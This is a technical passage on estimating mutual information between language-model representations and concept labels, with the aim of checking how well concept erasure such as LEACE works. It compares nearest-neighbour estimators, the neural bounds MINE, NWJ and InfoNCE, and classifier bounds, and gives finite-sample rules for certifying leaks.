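Real representations may be easier than the running example, where the noise fills all 768 dimensions. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that distance concentration depends on the data's intrinsic dimension, meaning the number of dimensions in which the data vary, rather than the number of coordinates. Ross's formula doesn't contain d, so using it doesn't require knowing the intrinsic dimension. But Avitan and colleagues' lowest estimate of the intrinsic dimension of language model representations was 34. At the rate n^(−2/(d+2)), halving the bias in 34 dimensions takes about 260,000 times as many samples.

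The estimate also depends on the scale of each coordinate. If both classes have covariance matrix S, the squared distances within a class have a standard deviation of √(8 tr(S²)), so a few coordinates with large variances can determine which points are neighbours. Multiplying the informative coordinate of the running example by 100 would not change the mutual information, but it would bring the estimate close to 0.53 nats. Standardising the coordinates can therefore change the estimate substantially.

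A more direct remedy is to reduce the number of dimensions before estimating. *Estimation of mutual information for real-valued data with error bars* (Holmes and Nemenman, 2019) recommends this when no choice of k gives a stable estimate. By the data processing inequality, an accurate estimate for the reduced data is a lower bound on the mutual information for the whole representation.

PCA is a common choice, but it doesn't use the label. It works in the running example because the difference between the classes gives the informative direction a variance of 3.25, while all others have a variance of 1. If 50 other directions had variances of 10, keeping the top 50 components would discard all the information. In the example with variances 1 and 4, every direction is equally informative, so there is no basis for choosing some over others.

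One can instead use the label to choose the direction. With 50,000 samples of the running example, a linear classifier trained on half would find the direction between the means almost exactly. Applying Ross's estimator to the classifier's scores on the other half would then give a value only slightly below 0.53 nats.

The split is essential because, with 1,000 points in 768 dimensions, some direction almost certainly separates the classes even if the labels are random. Projected onto that direction, the same points would appear to contain all the information about the label. After LEACE, the scores must come from a nonlinear classifier.

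### Checking for drift with smaller samples

Holmes and Nemenman also propose a way to detect bias when the true answer is unknown. Since the bias usually depends on the sample size, they look for a drift in the estimate as the sample shrinks:

1. Split the data at random into equal parts that do not overlap, first into two, then three, and so on up to about ten.
2. Estimate the mutual information in each part, and record the mean and variance for each number of parts.
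3. Fit the variances to the formula B/N, where N is the size of a part and B is a constant. This gives the error bar for the full data set.
4. Repeat for several values of k. Among those with no drift larger than the error bars, choose the one with the smallest error bars.

One test divided 400 samples of two correlated Gaussian variables, which share 0.32 bits of mutual information, into parts of different sizes. With k = 20 neighbours, the estimates were too low in the smaller parts, and with k = 1 they were unnecessarily noisy. With k = 4 they stayed close to the true value at every size.

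The parts must not contain repeated samples, because duplicates inflate the estimate. This rules out the bootstrap, a standard way of getting error bars by drawing from the data with replacement. For 200 samples from the same distribution, independent data sets gave estimates of 0.32 ± 0.12 bits, while bootstrapping a single data set gave 1.32 ± 0.21 bits.

Holmes and Nemenman warn against extrapolating the drift to an infinite sample, because the form of the bias is unknown. Zhao and Lai's simulations show one way extrapolation could mislead: in four or more dimensions, the entropy bias first grew with the sample size and only later shrank, because errors of opposite sign had partly cancelled in small samples. Holmes and Nemenman also want the estimate to be stable over about a tenfold range of sample sizes before calling it unbiased.

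In 768 dimensions, checking whether the estimate drifts with sample size does not always expose the bias. For the running example, Ross's estimate rises from about 0.18 nats with 5,000 samples to 0.21 with 50,000, a small but detectable drift. If the class means are 1 apart instead of 3, the true mutual information is 0.11 nats, and the best linear classifier is right 69% of the time. The estimate is then about 0.020 nats with 1,000 samples and 0.024 with 10,000, a difference no larger than the sampling noise. It would pass the drift check at less than a quarter of the true value, because the bias shrinks too slowly to be detected over a tenfold change in sample size.

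## How do the neural bounds MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE work?

Nearest-neighbour estimates fail in the running example because 767 coordinates of noise obscure the single informative one. Neural estimators instead train a network, called a critic, to find the informative directions. The critic takes a representation x and a label z and outputs a score T(x, z), which should be high for pairs that occur together and low for pairs matched at random. MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE are three formulas that turn these scores into a lower bound on the mutual information, and training adjusts the critic to maximize the bound.

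### The Donsker-Varadhan bound

Let P be the joint distribution of X and Z, and let Q be the distribution they would have if they were independent. The mutual information is the KL divergence of P from Q. A theorem by Donsker and Varadhan implies that for every critic T with finite expectations,

I(X;Z) ≥ E_P[T] − ln E_Q[e^T].

To see why, we can reweight Q with the critic, multiplying the probability of each pair by e^T and dividing by E_Q[e^T] so that the probabilities again sum to 1. This gives a distribution G with ln(G/Q) = T − ln E_Q[e^T], so the right-hand side of the bound is E_P[ln(G/Q)]. The mutual information is E_P[ln(P/Q)]. Subtracting the right-hand side from it leaves E_P[ln(P/G)], the KL divergence of P from G, which is never negative.

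The bound is exact when G equals P, which requires

T*(x, z) = ln[p(z|x) / p(z)] + any constant.

The optimal critic therefore compares the probability of a label given the representation with the label's overall frequency. In the running example, with the constant set to zero, a representation at the centre of one cloud scores 0.68 with that cloud's label and −3.8 with the other.

### Training MINE

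Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, turned this bound into an estimator called MINE. Applied to a representation and a label, it works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of b pairs from the data. These are samples from P.
2. Shuffle the labels within the batch. The new pairs serve as samples from Q.
3. Calculate the mean of T over the true pairs, minus the logarithm of the mean of e^T over the shuffled pairs.
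4. Adjust the critic's weights slightly in the direction that raises this value (its gradient).
5. Repeat with new batches until the value stops rising, and use the final value as the estimate.

For two 20-dimensional Gaussian variables, MINE came much closer to the true value than the KSG nearest-neighbour estimator.

The gradient in step 4 is biased. The gradient of the true bound is

E_P[∇T] − E_Q[e^T ∇T] / E_Q[e^T].

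The numerator and denominator of the fraction are averages over the same small batch of pairs, and the expected value of a ratio is not the ratio of the expected values. Averaging the gradients of many batches therefore gives a biased estimate of the bound's gradient. Belghazi and colleagues replace the denominator with a moving average over past batches, which makes the bias small if the learning rate is small.

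Adding a constant to T leaves the bound unchanged, so the scores can drift upward until e^T is too large to compute reliably. *Machine Learning the Entropy to Estimate Free Energy Differences without Sampling Transitions* (2025) cites later work in which the moving average failed to stop this drift. That work instead adds a penalty that keeps the average of e^T near a fixed value.

The value in step 3 is biased too. On average, the logarithm of a batch average is too low, and MINE subtracts it, so for a fixed critic the estimate is too high. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, conclude that MINE's estimates are neither upper nor lower bounds. For labels this error is small. If the representation determines a balanced binary label, the estimate from the optimal critic is about 0.008 nats too high with batches of 64. *On Mutual Information Neural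 Estimation for Localization* (2025) gives numerical instability and overfitting as further reasons why a trained MINE does not guarantee a lower bound.

Belghazi and colleagues prove that MINE converges to the true mutual information as the sample grows, given a suitable network. They also give a sample size that ensures a chosen accuracy. If the scores stay between −1 and 1 and the tolerated error is 0.1 nats, one term of their formula requires 400 samples per network parameter. For a small MLP with 768 inputs and 128 hidden units, that is about 39 million samples. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee the chosen accuracy in that case.

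### NWJ

MINE's biases arise because it takes the logarithm of an expectation. Poole and colleagues show how to replace that logarithm with a straight line. A logarithm lies below each of its tangents, so for any positive numbers y and a,

ln y ≤ y/a + ln a − 1.

Setting a = e simplifies this to ln y ≤ y/e. Applied to the Donsker-Varadhan bound, it gives

I(X;Z) ≥ E_P[T] − E_Q[e^(T−1)].

This is the NWJ bound, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan. It contains only plain averages, so for a fixed critic, batch estimates of its value and gradient are unbiased.

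The cost is that NWJ is never higher than the Donsker-Varadhan bound for the same critic. The two agree only where the tangent touches the curve, at E_Q[e^T] = e. The optimal critic is therefore unique:

T*(x, z) = 1 + ln[p(z|x) / p(z)].

In the running example, this critic gives the correct 0.53 nats. If the constant is 0 instead of 1, NWJ gives 0.16 nats, and if it is 3, NWJ gives −3.9. The Donsker-Varadhan bound is 0.53 in all three cases.

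Poole and colleagues also found that MINE's moving-average gradient is the exact gradient of a tangent bound in which *a* equals the moving average. One could therefore train the critic as in MINE but calculate the final estimate from the tangent bound, which is a valid lower bound.

### InfoNCE

Van den Oord and colleagues introduced InfoNCE in 2018 for learning representations. It turns estimation into a multiple-choice test. Take a batch of B pairs. For each representation x_i, the critic scores all B labels in the batch, and a softmax (exponentiating the scores and dividing by their sum) turns the scores into probabilities. The bound is high if x_i's own label gets a high probability:

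I(X;Z) ≥ E[(1/B) Σ_i ln( e^T(x_i,z_i) / ((1/B) Σ_j e^T(x_i,z_j)) )].

The right-hand side is ln B minus the cross-entropy loss of predicting which position in the batch holds x_i's label. The uncertainty about that position is ln B before seeing the batch, so the difference can't exceed the mutual information between the position and the batch's contents. The contents carry information about the position only through the dependence between x_i and its label, so this mutual information can't exceed I(X;Z).

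The sum in the denominator includes the numerator, so the fraction is at most B, and InfoNCE cannot exceed ln B. With batches of 64, the cap is 4.16 nats, or 6 bits. *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021), which applies InfoNCE to physical systems, notes that the cap is no concern when the information is a few bits. The cap is also no concern for most concept labels, since their information is at most ln K, which is usually well below ln B.

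InfoNCE underestimates the mutual information even when the true value is below the cap. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, show that its maximum is a generalised Jensen-Shannon divergence, not the mutual information. Suppose the representation determines a balanced binary label, so the true value is 1 bit. In a batch of two, half the time the labels are identical, so they can't be matched to their representations. This limits InfoNCE to at most 0.5 bits. The maximum rises to 0.78 bits with batches of four and 0.99 with batches of 64. For 18 equally common part-of-speech tags, batches of 64 give at most 3.96 of the 4.17 bits.

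The optimal critic for this version of InfoNCE is ln[p(z|x) / p(z)] + c(x), where c can be any function of the representation because it cancels in the softmax. The probability ratio therefore can't be recovered from the scores alone. Ryu and colleagues fix this by adding the answer that none of the B candidates belongs, but there is an easier solution when the label is discrete.

### For a label, a classifier is enough

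These methods use shuffled pairs or batches because an expectation over Q is usually hard to calculate. But a label has only K values, so one can simply sum over them. Let q(k|x) be the probability that a classifier assigns to class k, and use the critic

T(x, z) = ln[q(z|x) / p(z)].

Under Q, the label is independent of the representation, so

E_Q[e^T] = E_X[Σ_k p_k · q(k|x) / p_k] = 1,

because the classifier's probabilities sum to 1. The logarithm in the Donsker-Varadhan bound is then zero, and what remains is

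E_P[ln q(z|x)] − E[ln p(z)] = H(Z) − (the classifier's cross-entropy loss).

An ordinary probe therefore already computes a variational bound. NWJ gives the same value if one adds 1 to the critic. InfoNCE approaches this value as the batch grows, because labels in a large batch occur in nearly their true proportions.

A more general critic adds nothing to the best value one can reach. Any critic T can be turned into a classifier by normalising its scores over the classes:

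q(k|x) = p_k e^T(x,k) / Σ_j p_j e^T(x,j).

The bound from this classifier is

E_P[T] − E_X[ln Σ_j p_j e^T(x,j)].

The Donsker-Varadhan bound differs from the classifier bound only in taking the logarithm after averaging over X, which makes the subtracted term larger by Jensen's inequality. For the same scores, the classifier bound is therefore at least as high as Donsker-Varadhan, which is at least as high as NWJ. For example, adding 1 to an optimal critic's scores for a random half of the representations and subtracting 1 for the other half leaves the classifier unchanged but lowers the Donsker-Varadhan bound by 0.43 nats. General critics are useful when Z is continuous or has too many values to sum over.

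*Rethinking Softmax with Cross-Entropy* (Qin, Kim and Gedeon, 2019) proves the link between classifiers and mutual information. It also compares the methods on mixtures of five Gaussian classes, using 60,000 samples for balanced classes and 90,000 for unbalanced ones. The table gives the results in nats.

| Dimensions | Balanced: true value | MINE | Classifier | Unbalanced: true value | MINE | Classifier |
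|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 1.30 | 1.22 | 1.28 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 1.54 | 1.46 | 1.48 | 1.44 | 1.27 | 1.31 |
| 10 | 1.60 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 1.48 | 1.22 | 1.34 |

The classifier did at least as well as MINE in six of the eight cases. Both always underestimated the mutual information, and for unbalanced classes the error grew with the number of dimensions.

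For the unbalanced data, these classifiers used a softmax that accounts for class frequencies. An ordinary softmax classifier gave 1.11 nats in one dimension and 1.31 in two, both above the true value. These estimates were probably too high because Qin and colleagues' formula for the ordinary softmax subtracts the loss from ln 5 = 1.61, the entropy of balanced labels, while the entropy of these labels is only 1.49. Subtracting the loss from the correct entropy gives a valid bound without a special softmax.

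### Why the value must come from held-out data

All these bounds apply to population averages. Poole and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes unlimited data and no overfitting. On the data used to train the critic, the formulas can give a high value even when the mutual information is zero.

For example, a linear classifier that separates 1,000 randomly labelled points in 768 dimensions can give every training label a probability close to 1. Its training loss is close to zero, so the formula gives the full entropy H(Z), about 0.69 nats.

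MINE fails in the same way. Suppose the critic scores every representation 0 with its recorded label and hugely negative with the other label. Shuffling leaves about half of the representations with their original label, so the mean of e^T over the shuffled pairs is about ½, and the estimate is about −ln ½ = 0.69 nats. An erasure that removed nothing would give the same result. If Z were continuous, shuffling would almost never recreate a true pair, and the estimate could reach about ln n, or 10.8 nats for 50,000 samples, which might arouse suspicion.

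The remedy is to train the critic on one part of the data and calculate the bound on another. With a fixed classifier and a known H(Z), the bound on held-out data is an average of independent terms, and its standard error does not depend on the number of dimensions. In the running example, the terms have a standard deviation of 0.48 nats under the best classifier, so 10,000 held-out points give a standard error of about 0.005 nats. Anyone who tries several critics should choose among them on a third part of the data, because the best of many results on the same test set will be slightly too high.

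However, held-out values tend to be too low. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) reports this in every case tested. In synthetic data, the training-set value was more accurate when taken at the point in training where the held-out value peaked. This may be because mild overfitting offsets the critic's imperfections. These errors aren't guaranteed to cancel, so the training-set value can't serve as a lower bound.

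### Variance grows with the information

Even with the optimal critic, MINE and NWJ have to estimate E_Q[e^T] from a limited number of shuffled pairs. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, calculated how noisy this is. Let r = P/Q be the true probability ratio, whose mean under Q is 1. Then

Var_Q[r] = E_Q[r²] − 1 = E_P[r] − 1 ≥ e^I − 1.

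The middle step holds because weighting Q by r gives P, and the last follows from Jensen's inequality. The average of r over n shuffled pairs therefore has a variance of at least (e^I − 1)/n. The variance of NWJ is at least this large, and so is that of MINE when n is large. This determines the minimum number of shuffled pairs needed for a standard deviation of 0.1 nats:

| Mutual information | e^I − 1 | Shuffled pairs needed |
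|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 1 | 100 |
| 4.17 bits (18 equally common tags) | 17 | 1,700 |
| 10 bits | 1,023 | about 100,000 |
| 20 bits | about 1 million | about 100 million |

For one bit, the minimum variance is only 1/n. With concept labels, the variance also has an upper limit, which Song and Ermon's general result lacks. Since r = p(z|x)/p(z) is at most 1/p(z), its mean under P is at most Σ p_k · (1/p_k) = K. The variance of the average is therefore at most (K − 1)/n, however unbalanced the classes are. The classifier bound doesn't have this noise, because E_Q[e^T] is exactly 1.

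To reduce the variance, Song and Ermon propose an estimator called SMILE, which limits e^T to the range from e^(−τ) to e^τ when averaging over shuffled pairs. In their tests it had much less variance than NWJ, but it is not guaranteed to be a lower bound. For a balanced binary label, these limits can make the estimate worse overall. If the representation determines the label, the optimal e^T is 2 for the correct label and 0 for the wrong one. With τ = 1, the upper limit of 2.72 has no effect, but the lower limit raises the zeros to 0.37, which reduces the estimate from 0.69 to 0.52 nats.

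### Tests of independence, data processing and additivity

Song and Ermon also checked whether the estimators respect three properties of mutual information:

- Independence: the estimate is zero for independent variables.
- Data processing: applying a function to a variable does not raise the estimate.
- Additivity: two independent copies of a problem have twice the information of one.

The experiments compared MINE, InfoNCE, SMILE and a generative method, which fits separate models to the joint distribution and to each variable. The data were handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). One variable was an image, and the other was the top t rows of the same image.

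With no rows visible, the variables are independent, and MINE, InfoNCE and SMILE correctly gave estimates of about zero, but the generative method did not. The data-processing test paired two copies of the image with its top t rows and its top t − 3 rows. The extra copy and the smaller set of rows add no information, so the estimate should be the same as for one copy and the top t rows. InfoNCE and SMILE passed on both datasets, but MINE did poorly on the digits, possibly because of numerical instability, and the generative method did poorly on the photographs.

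The additivity test used two independent images, which should double the estimate. MINE, InfoNCE and SMILE passed only when very few rows were visible. With many rows, they gave about the same estimate for two images as for one. Only the generative method came close to doubling its estimate.

An image shares a lot of information with its own top rows, so the estimates for one image may already have been near their limit. Two independent inputs with one binary label each share at most 2 bits with their labels in total, far below InfoNCE's cap of 6 bits for batches of 64. The failure of additivity, the cap and the exponential variance are therefore mainly problems when the mutual information is large. Foresti and colleagues also say that the theoretical limits of these estimators are most serious when the true information is large.

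The generative method's failure with independent variables is more relevant to erasure, because a good eraser leaves little or no information. The Gaussian plug-in estimate has the same weakness, since it also fits separate models. Overfitting and numerical instability can also affect estimates for labels, but evaluating a classifier on held-out data avoids most of these problems. The main remaining problem is that the critic may fail to find the information.

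### Why a low value may mean a weak critic

Pimentel and colleagues show that the mutual information exceeds the classifier bound by exactly the average KL divergence of the true label probabilities p(·|x) from the classifier's predictions q(·|x). Held-out data let us estimate the bound but not the divergence. If the bound is 0.05 nats after erasure, the representation may contain anywhere from 0.05 nats of information to the full 0.69.

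Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, found clear evidence of estimates falling short of the true mutual information in a speech model with 24 layers. They trained critics to identify which of 76 words a recording contained, using the representations at different layers. With a linear critic, the estimate rose towards the middle layers and then fell. Each layer is computed from the one before, so the data processing inequality rules out a real rise, and the linear critic must have missed information in the early layers. An MLP critic gave higher estimates, and fine-tuning all the remaining layers of the speech model as part of the critic gave the highest.

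In the early layers, the fine-tuned critic gave a higher estimate of the information than the linear one but had slightly lower accuracy. The two measures can rank critics differently because the estimate is based on cross-entropy, which depends on how much probability the critic gives the correct label, while accuracy depends only on which label gets the highest probability. Choosing a critic by accuracy alone can therefore give a looser bound.

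Weak critics are especially misleading after erasure. If the estimate falls after an edit, the information may have decreased, or it may have become harder for that critic to detect, as happened with linear classifiers in the example of four points in the plane. An eraser trained to defeat a particular kind of network makes critics of that kind the least informative test, just as LEACE makes linear probes uninformative.

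A critic can also be flexible enough in principle but still fail to learn, as one MLP did with gender in Gemma 3 12B after LEACE. A later MLP reached 60.6% accuracy, which implies that the first missed at least about 0.03 bits, subject to sampling error. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* similarly objects that when an estimator trains its critic on one part of the data and evaluates it on another, nothing in the procedure shows when the critic has learned enough.

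Several critics are therefore better than one, and it makes sense to include the model's own later layers. These are already adapted to the unedited representations, and Choi and colleagues' experiment suggests that they can find information that small probes miss. Training each critic on increasing amounts of data also helps. If the held-out value is still rising when the critic is trained on the full training set, the critic has probably not found all the information. A flat curve is harder to interpret, because the loss can stay level for a long time before it drops, as it did for the image networks trained on QLEACE's output.

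## How large a lower bound can a finite sample support?

A classifier's lower bound on the mutual information, H(Z) minus its cross-entropy loss, never exceeds the true value when the loss is computed over the whole population, but it can by chance on a finite test set. Certifying a leak therefore requires a rule that computes a number from the samples that is below the true mutual information with a stated confidence, such as 99%. If this guarantee holds for every possible distribution of the data, the number is a distribution-free lower bound.

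McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that a finite sample cannot reliably support a large lower bound on mutual information. If a rule outputs a valid lower bound with probability at least 99% for every distribution, then given n ≥ 50 samples, its output exceeds 2 ln n + 5 nats with probability at most 4%, however large the true mutual information is. For 50,000 samples, this threshold is 26.6 nats.

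The limit exists because the bound must hold for every distribution that could plausibly have produced the sample. In *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density*, Donoho (1988) gives a general method for constructing lower bounds, which is to form a confidence region of distributions around the observed data and report the smallest value of the quantity within it. For mutual information, some distribution with a fairly low value is always hard to rule out.

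### The proof for KL divergence

McAllester and Stratos first prove a simpler result about the KL divergence of P from Q. Suppose we know P exactly but have only n samples from Q. Then a lower bound that is valid with probability 1 − δ exceeds ln n with probability at most 4δ. The proof has four steps:

1. Mix a small share of P into Q to get a new distribution, Q̃ = (1 − 1/n)Q + (1/n)P.
2. Every outcome is at least 1/n times as likely under Q̃ as under P. The ratio P/Q̃ is therefore at most n, and the KL divergence of P from Q̃ is at most ln n. On samples from Q̃, a valid lower bound can exceed ln n with probability at most δ.
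3. To sample from Q̃, draw each point from P with probability 1/n and from Q otherwise. All n points come from Q with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is at least ¼ for n ≥ 2.
4. When that happens, the sample looks exactly like one from Q. If the bound exceeded ln n with probability greater than 4δ on samples from Q, it would exceed ln n with probability greater than ¼ · 4δ = δ on samples from Q̃. That contradicts step 2.

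For example, suppose P and Q do not overlap, so the KL divergence is infinite. With n = 1,000, mixing 0.1% of P into Q reduces the divergence to 6.9 nats. More than a third of 1,000-point samples from the mixture contain no point from P, so they provide no evidence that the divergence is finite.

### From KL divergence to mutual information

For mutual information, P is the joint distribution and Q is the product of the marginals. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch et al., 2019) restates the result for samples from both P and Q, and concludes that a high-confidence lower bound needs a number of samples exponential in the mutual information. But the proof changes Q while keeping P fixed, which is impossible for mutual information because the joint distribution determines the marginals. The argument therefore might not apply to a rule that has to be valid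 only for mutual information.

McAllester and Stratos close this gap with a second proof. The mutual information of two discrete variables is at most the entropy of either one, so a lower bound on mutual information is also a lower bound on entropy. Continuous variables reduce to this case because sufficiently fine bins preserve almost all of their mutual information. They therefore only need to show that no sample can guarantee a large entropy.

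That argument resembles the birthday problem. From a distribution with a huge number of possible outcomes, keep the kn² most likely ones and spread the remaining probability evenly over another kn². The new distribution has at most 2kn² outcomes, so its entropy is at most 2 ln n + ln 2k. The pattern of repeats in a sample can't distinguish the two distributions unless one of the rarer outcomes occurs twice. Such a repeat has a probability of at most about 1/(2k) under either distribution. Setting k = 34 makes the total chance of failure less than 4% and gives a limit of 2 ln n + 4.2, slightly below the 2 ln n + 5 in the theorem.

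### The error in MINE's sample-size formula

These results conflict with Belghazi and colleagues' theorem for MINE. If the critic's scores T lie between −M and M, their formula gives a required number of samples that grows only polynomially with M. McAllester and Stratos traced the conflict to a mistake in the proof.

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality. If n independent values lie in a range of width R, their average differs from its expected value by more than t with probability at most 2 exp(−2nt²/R²). Belghazi and colleagues use the same range for T and e^T. But e^T can lie anywhere between e^(−M) and e^M, so the number of samples needed grows exponentially with M. The proof also omits a factor of e^M when it goes from the average of e^T to its logarithm.

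Correcting both steps multiplies the number of samples by roughly 10 for M = 1 and by roughly 5 million for M = 5. For a small MLP with scores between −1 and 1, the original formula requires 39 million samples, so the corrected proof would need about ten times as many. The Donsker-Varadhan bound cannot exceed 2M, the width of T's range, so measuring I nats requires M to be at least I/2. The corrected sample size therefore grows exponentially with the mutual information, as the new theorems would suggest. For a binary label, M can stay small, so the correction is only a constant factor.

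### Estimating a difference of entropies

McAllester and Stratos also propose an estimator that can reach large values but has no guarantees. It uses the identity I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). One fits a probability model of X alone and another of X given Y, and subtracts the second model's cross-entropy loss from the first's.

A model's cross-entropy loss is an upper bound on the true entropy, and such upper bounds are not subject to the logarithmic limit. If the loss on any one sample is at most F, then by Hoeffding's inequality the average loss on n samples is within F√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of its expected value with probability at least 1 − δ. But the difference between two upper bounds is neither an upper nor a lower bound, and the Gaussian formula J has the same weakness for non-Gaussian classes.

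The estimator was tested on pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian vectors with known mutual information. Every method trained for 3,000 steps on 128 samples each. The table gives the final estimates in nats.

| True value | InfoNCE | MINE | NWJ | Difference of entropies, Gaussian models | Difference of entropies, logistic models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.73 | 2.57 | 1.99 | 4.19 | 4.13 |
| 18.41 | 4.82 | 9.38 | 9.25 | 18.38 | 18.42 |
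| 106.29 | 4.85 | 34.56 | 50.46 | 104.18 | 104.16 |

InfoNCE stops at its cap of ln 128 = 4.85. MINE and NWJ give estimates well above that. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because those estimates are not high-confidence lower bounds. McAllester and Stratos describe both methods as highly unstable when the mutual information is large. They also tuned every method's settings to bring its final estimate as close as possible to the true value, which isn't possible with real data.

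The data suited the difference-of-entropies estimator particularly well, because the Gaussian models have the right form and the logistic ones are close to it. Ni and Lotz (2025), in *A Neural Difference-of-Entropies Estimator for Mutual Information*, repeated the test after cubing every coordinate of one vector. Cubing leaves the mutual information unchanged, but it gave the original estimator a large bias. Their own version fits both models with a single flexible network, so errors in the two entropies tend to cancel. It did better but still underestimated large values on the cubed data.

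McAllester and Stratos also applied their estimator to text, where it gave 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and 55 bits for English sentences and their German translations. After they shuffled the pairs, which should leave almost no mutual information, the estimates were −2.4 and −2.6 bits. These errors are small compared with 120 bits, but a binary label has at most 1 bit of entropy, so the estimator is a poor choice for measuring what remains of a concept after erasure.

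The main weakness of estimating mutual information as H(X) − H(X|Z) is that it requires modeling a high-dimensional X twice. For a concept label Z, one can use H(Z) − H(Z|X) instead, which leads back to the classifier bound and needs no model of X.

### Does the limit matter for concept labels?

A balanced binary label has an entropy of 0.693 nats, and a label with 18 equally common part-of-speech tags has an entropy of 2.89 nats. With 50,000 samples, ln n is 10.8 nats and the theorem's limit is 26.6 nats. Both exceed these entropies, so neither prevents us from certifying all the information about such a label.

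Sample size can limit the estimate when a label has very many classes. Foresti and colleagues give an example in which X determines which of K equally likely values the label takes. The mutual information is ln K, but n samples contain at most n different labels, and an estimator that assumes nothing about the distribution cannot go above ln n. If the label is a person's identity and there are a million people, the true value could be 13.8 nats, while such an estimator can reach only 10.8 nats with 50,000 samples. McAllester and Stratos proved a looser limit, which at this sample size is 26.6 nats, more than the 22.8 nats needed to identify one of 8 billion people.

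Knowing the label's distribution removes the problem. Suppose a system gives every record a random 64-bit identifier, which has an entropy of 44.4 nats by design. If a program recovers the identifier from the representation in all 1,000 test cases, its true success rate is at least 99.7% with 95% confidence. The mutual information is then at least 44.2 nats, far above the theorem's limit of 18.8 for this sample size. This conclusion depends on the identifiers being random. If the system had instead drawn them from a list of a billion, the mutual information could not exceed 20.7 nats, but a sample of 1,000 records would almost never contain a repeat to show that the list was limited.

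Engineers who test whether hardware leaks secrets are often in this position. In *Information Bounds and Convergence Rates for Side-Channel Security Evaluators*, Cassiers considers a device holding a secret value that is uniformly distributed over all strings of n bits. In what this field calls leakage certification, the evaluator trains a model to predict the secret from physical measurements of the device, then adds the model's average log-probability for the correct value to the secret's known entropy. The sum is a lower bound on the mutual information, and the formula is the same as the classifier bound for an erased concept.

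### Certifying a leak

Turning a classifier's loss into a certificate takes one more ingredient. Hoeffding's inequality needs bounded values, but the cross-entropy loss has no maximum, because a classifier can give the correct class a probability arbitrarily close to zero. Clipping the probabilities solves this. For a balanced binary label, the procedure is:

1. Train a classifier on one part of the erased data and fix it.
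2. Clip its predicted probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. The loss on each input then lies between 0.01 and 4.61 nats, a range of ln 99 = 4.60.
3. Calculate the average loss L̂ on m test samples that played no part in fitting the eraser or the classifier.
4. Add the Hoeffding term for confidence 1 − δ, which is 4.60 · √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)).
5. Subtract the total from H(Z).

With 10,000 test samples and 95% confidence, the Hoeffding term is 0.056 nats. The certified lower bound is therefore

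I(r(X);Z) ≥ H(Z) − L̂ − 0.056.

A positive lower bound certifies a leak, but there may still be a leak when the bound is negative. Clipping raises the loss on any one input by at most 0.01 nats. In the running example before erasure, a well-trained classifier would typically let us certify about 0.47 of the 0.53 nats.

The guarantee assumes independent test samples and a single classifier chosen in advance. Someone who tries 20 classifiers on the same test set and reports the best must replace δ with δ/20, which raises the term from 0.056 to 0.080 nats.

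H(Z) is also subject to error if the class frequencies are estimated from the sample. Near a 50-50 split, entropy hardly changes with the frequencies, so the error is negligible. For a label that splits 90 to 10, estimating the split from 10,000 samples adds an uncertainty of roughly 0.03 nats. The probabilities of the two possible errors must then sum to at most 5%.

### Tighter inequalities

This procedure cannot detect a leak of less than 0.056 nats, which is not very small. A classifier that is right two thirds of the time on a balanced label, and always gives its guess a probability of two thirds, has a bound of only 0.057 nats before the Hoeffding term is subtracted.

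Counting errors is often better for such weak predictors, because scoring each answer as right or wrong gives a range of 1 instead of 4.60. If a classifier is right on 60% of 10,000 test inputs, Hoeffding's inequality puts its true accuracy above 58.8% with 95% confidence. For a balanced label, this implies at least 0.015 nats of mutual information. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which *STaR-Bets* (Voráček and Orabona, 2025) describes as a classic method for yes-or-no outcomes, uses the exact binomial distribution and is tighter still when accuracy is high.

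The MLP that predicted sycophancy in Mistral 7B after LEACE was right on 92% of 2,400 test examples. If those examples were independent, its true accuracy was at least 91.0% by the Clopper-Pearson method, and at least 0.55 bits of the label's 0.99 bits remained. Its accuracy was the highest among 39 combinations of model and concept, so it may be partly due to luck. Allowing for all 39 lowers the bound only to about 0.53 bits.

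Losses contain more information than counts, and better inequalities can use it. Hoeffding's inequality is loose because it allows for the largest variance that the range permits. As Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means*, explain, empirical Bernstein inequalities use the variance in the sample instead. For losses with range R and sample standard deviation s, one such inequality by Maurer and Pontil replaces the Hoeffding term with

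s√(2 ln(2/δ)/m) + 7R ln(2/δ)/(3(m − 1)).

In the running example, s is about 0.48 nats, and the term falls from 0.056 to 0.017. The gain is larger after a nearly successful erasure, because a good classifier then gives both classes similar probabilities and its loss hardly varies. With a balanced label and 10,000 test samples, one can typically use this inequality to certify leaks down to about 0.008 nats. Half of that comes from the second term, which one can reduce by clipping more tightly, say to between 0.25 and 0.75, provided one chooses the limits before looking at the test data.

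The best current methods use betting to test whether the classifier's true mean loss could be m or more. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and, before seeing each test loss, bets that it will be below m. If the true mean is at least m, the gambler cannot expect to gain, so the money grows to 20 units with probability at most 5%. Reaching 20 units therefore rules out a true mean of m or more with 95% confidence. Setting m = H(Z) tests whether there is any leak.

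Shekhar and Ramdas prove that, in large samples, betting intervals are narrower than those from Maurer and Pontil's inequality and at least as narrow as those from an inequality that requires knowing the variance. They also show that the width is close to the smallest any valid method could achieve. Voráček and Orabona let each bet depend on how many samples are left and how much more the gambler needs to win. Applying this change to Hoeffding's inequality never widens the interval and sometimes narrows it.

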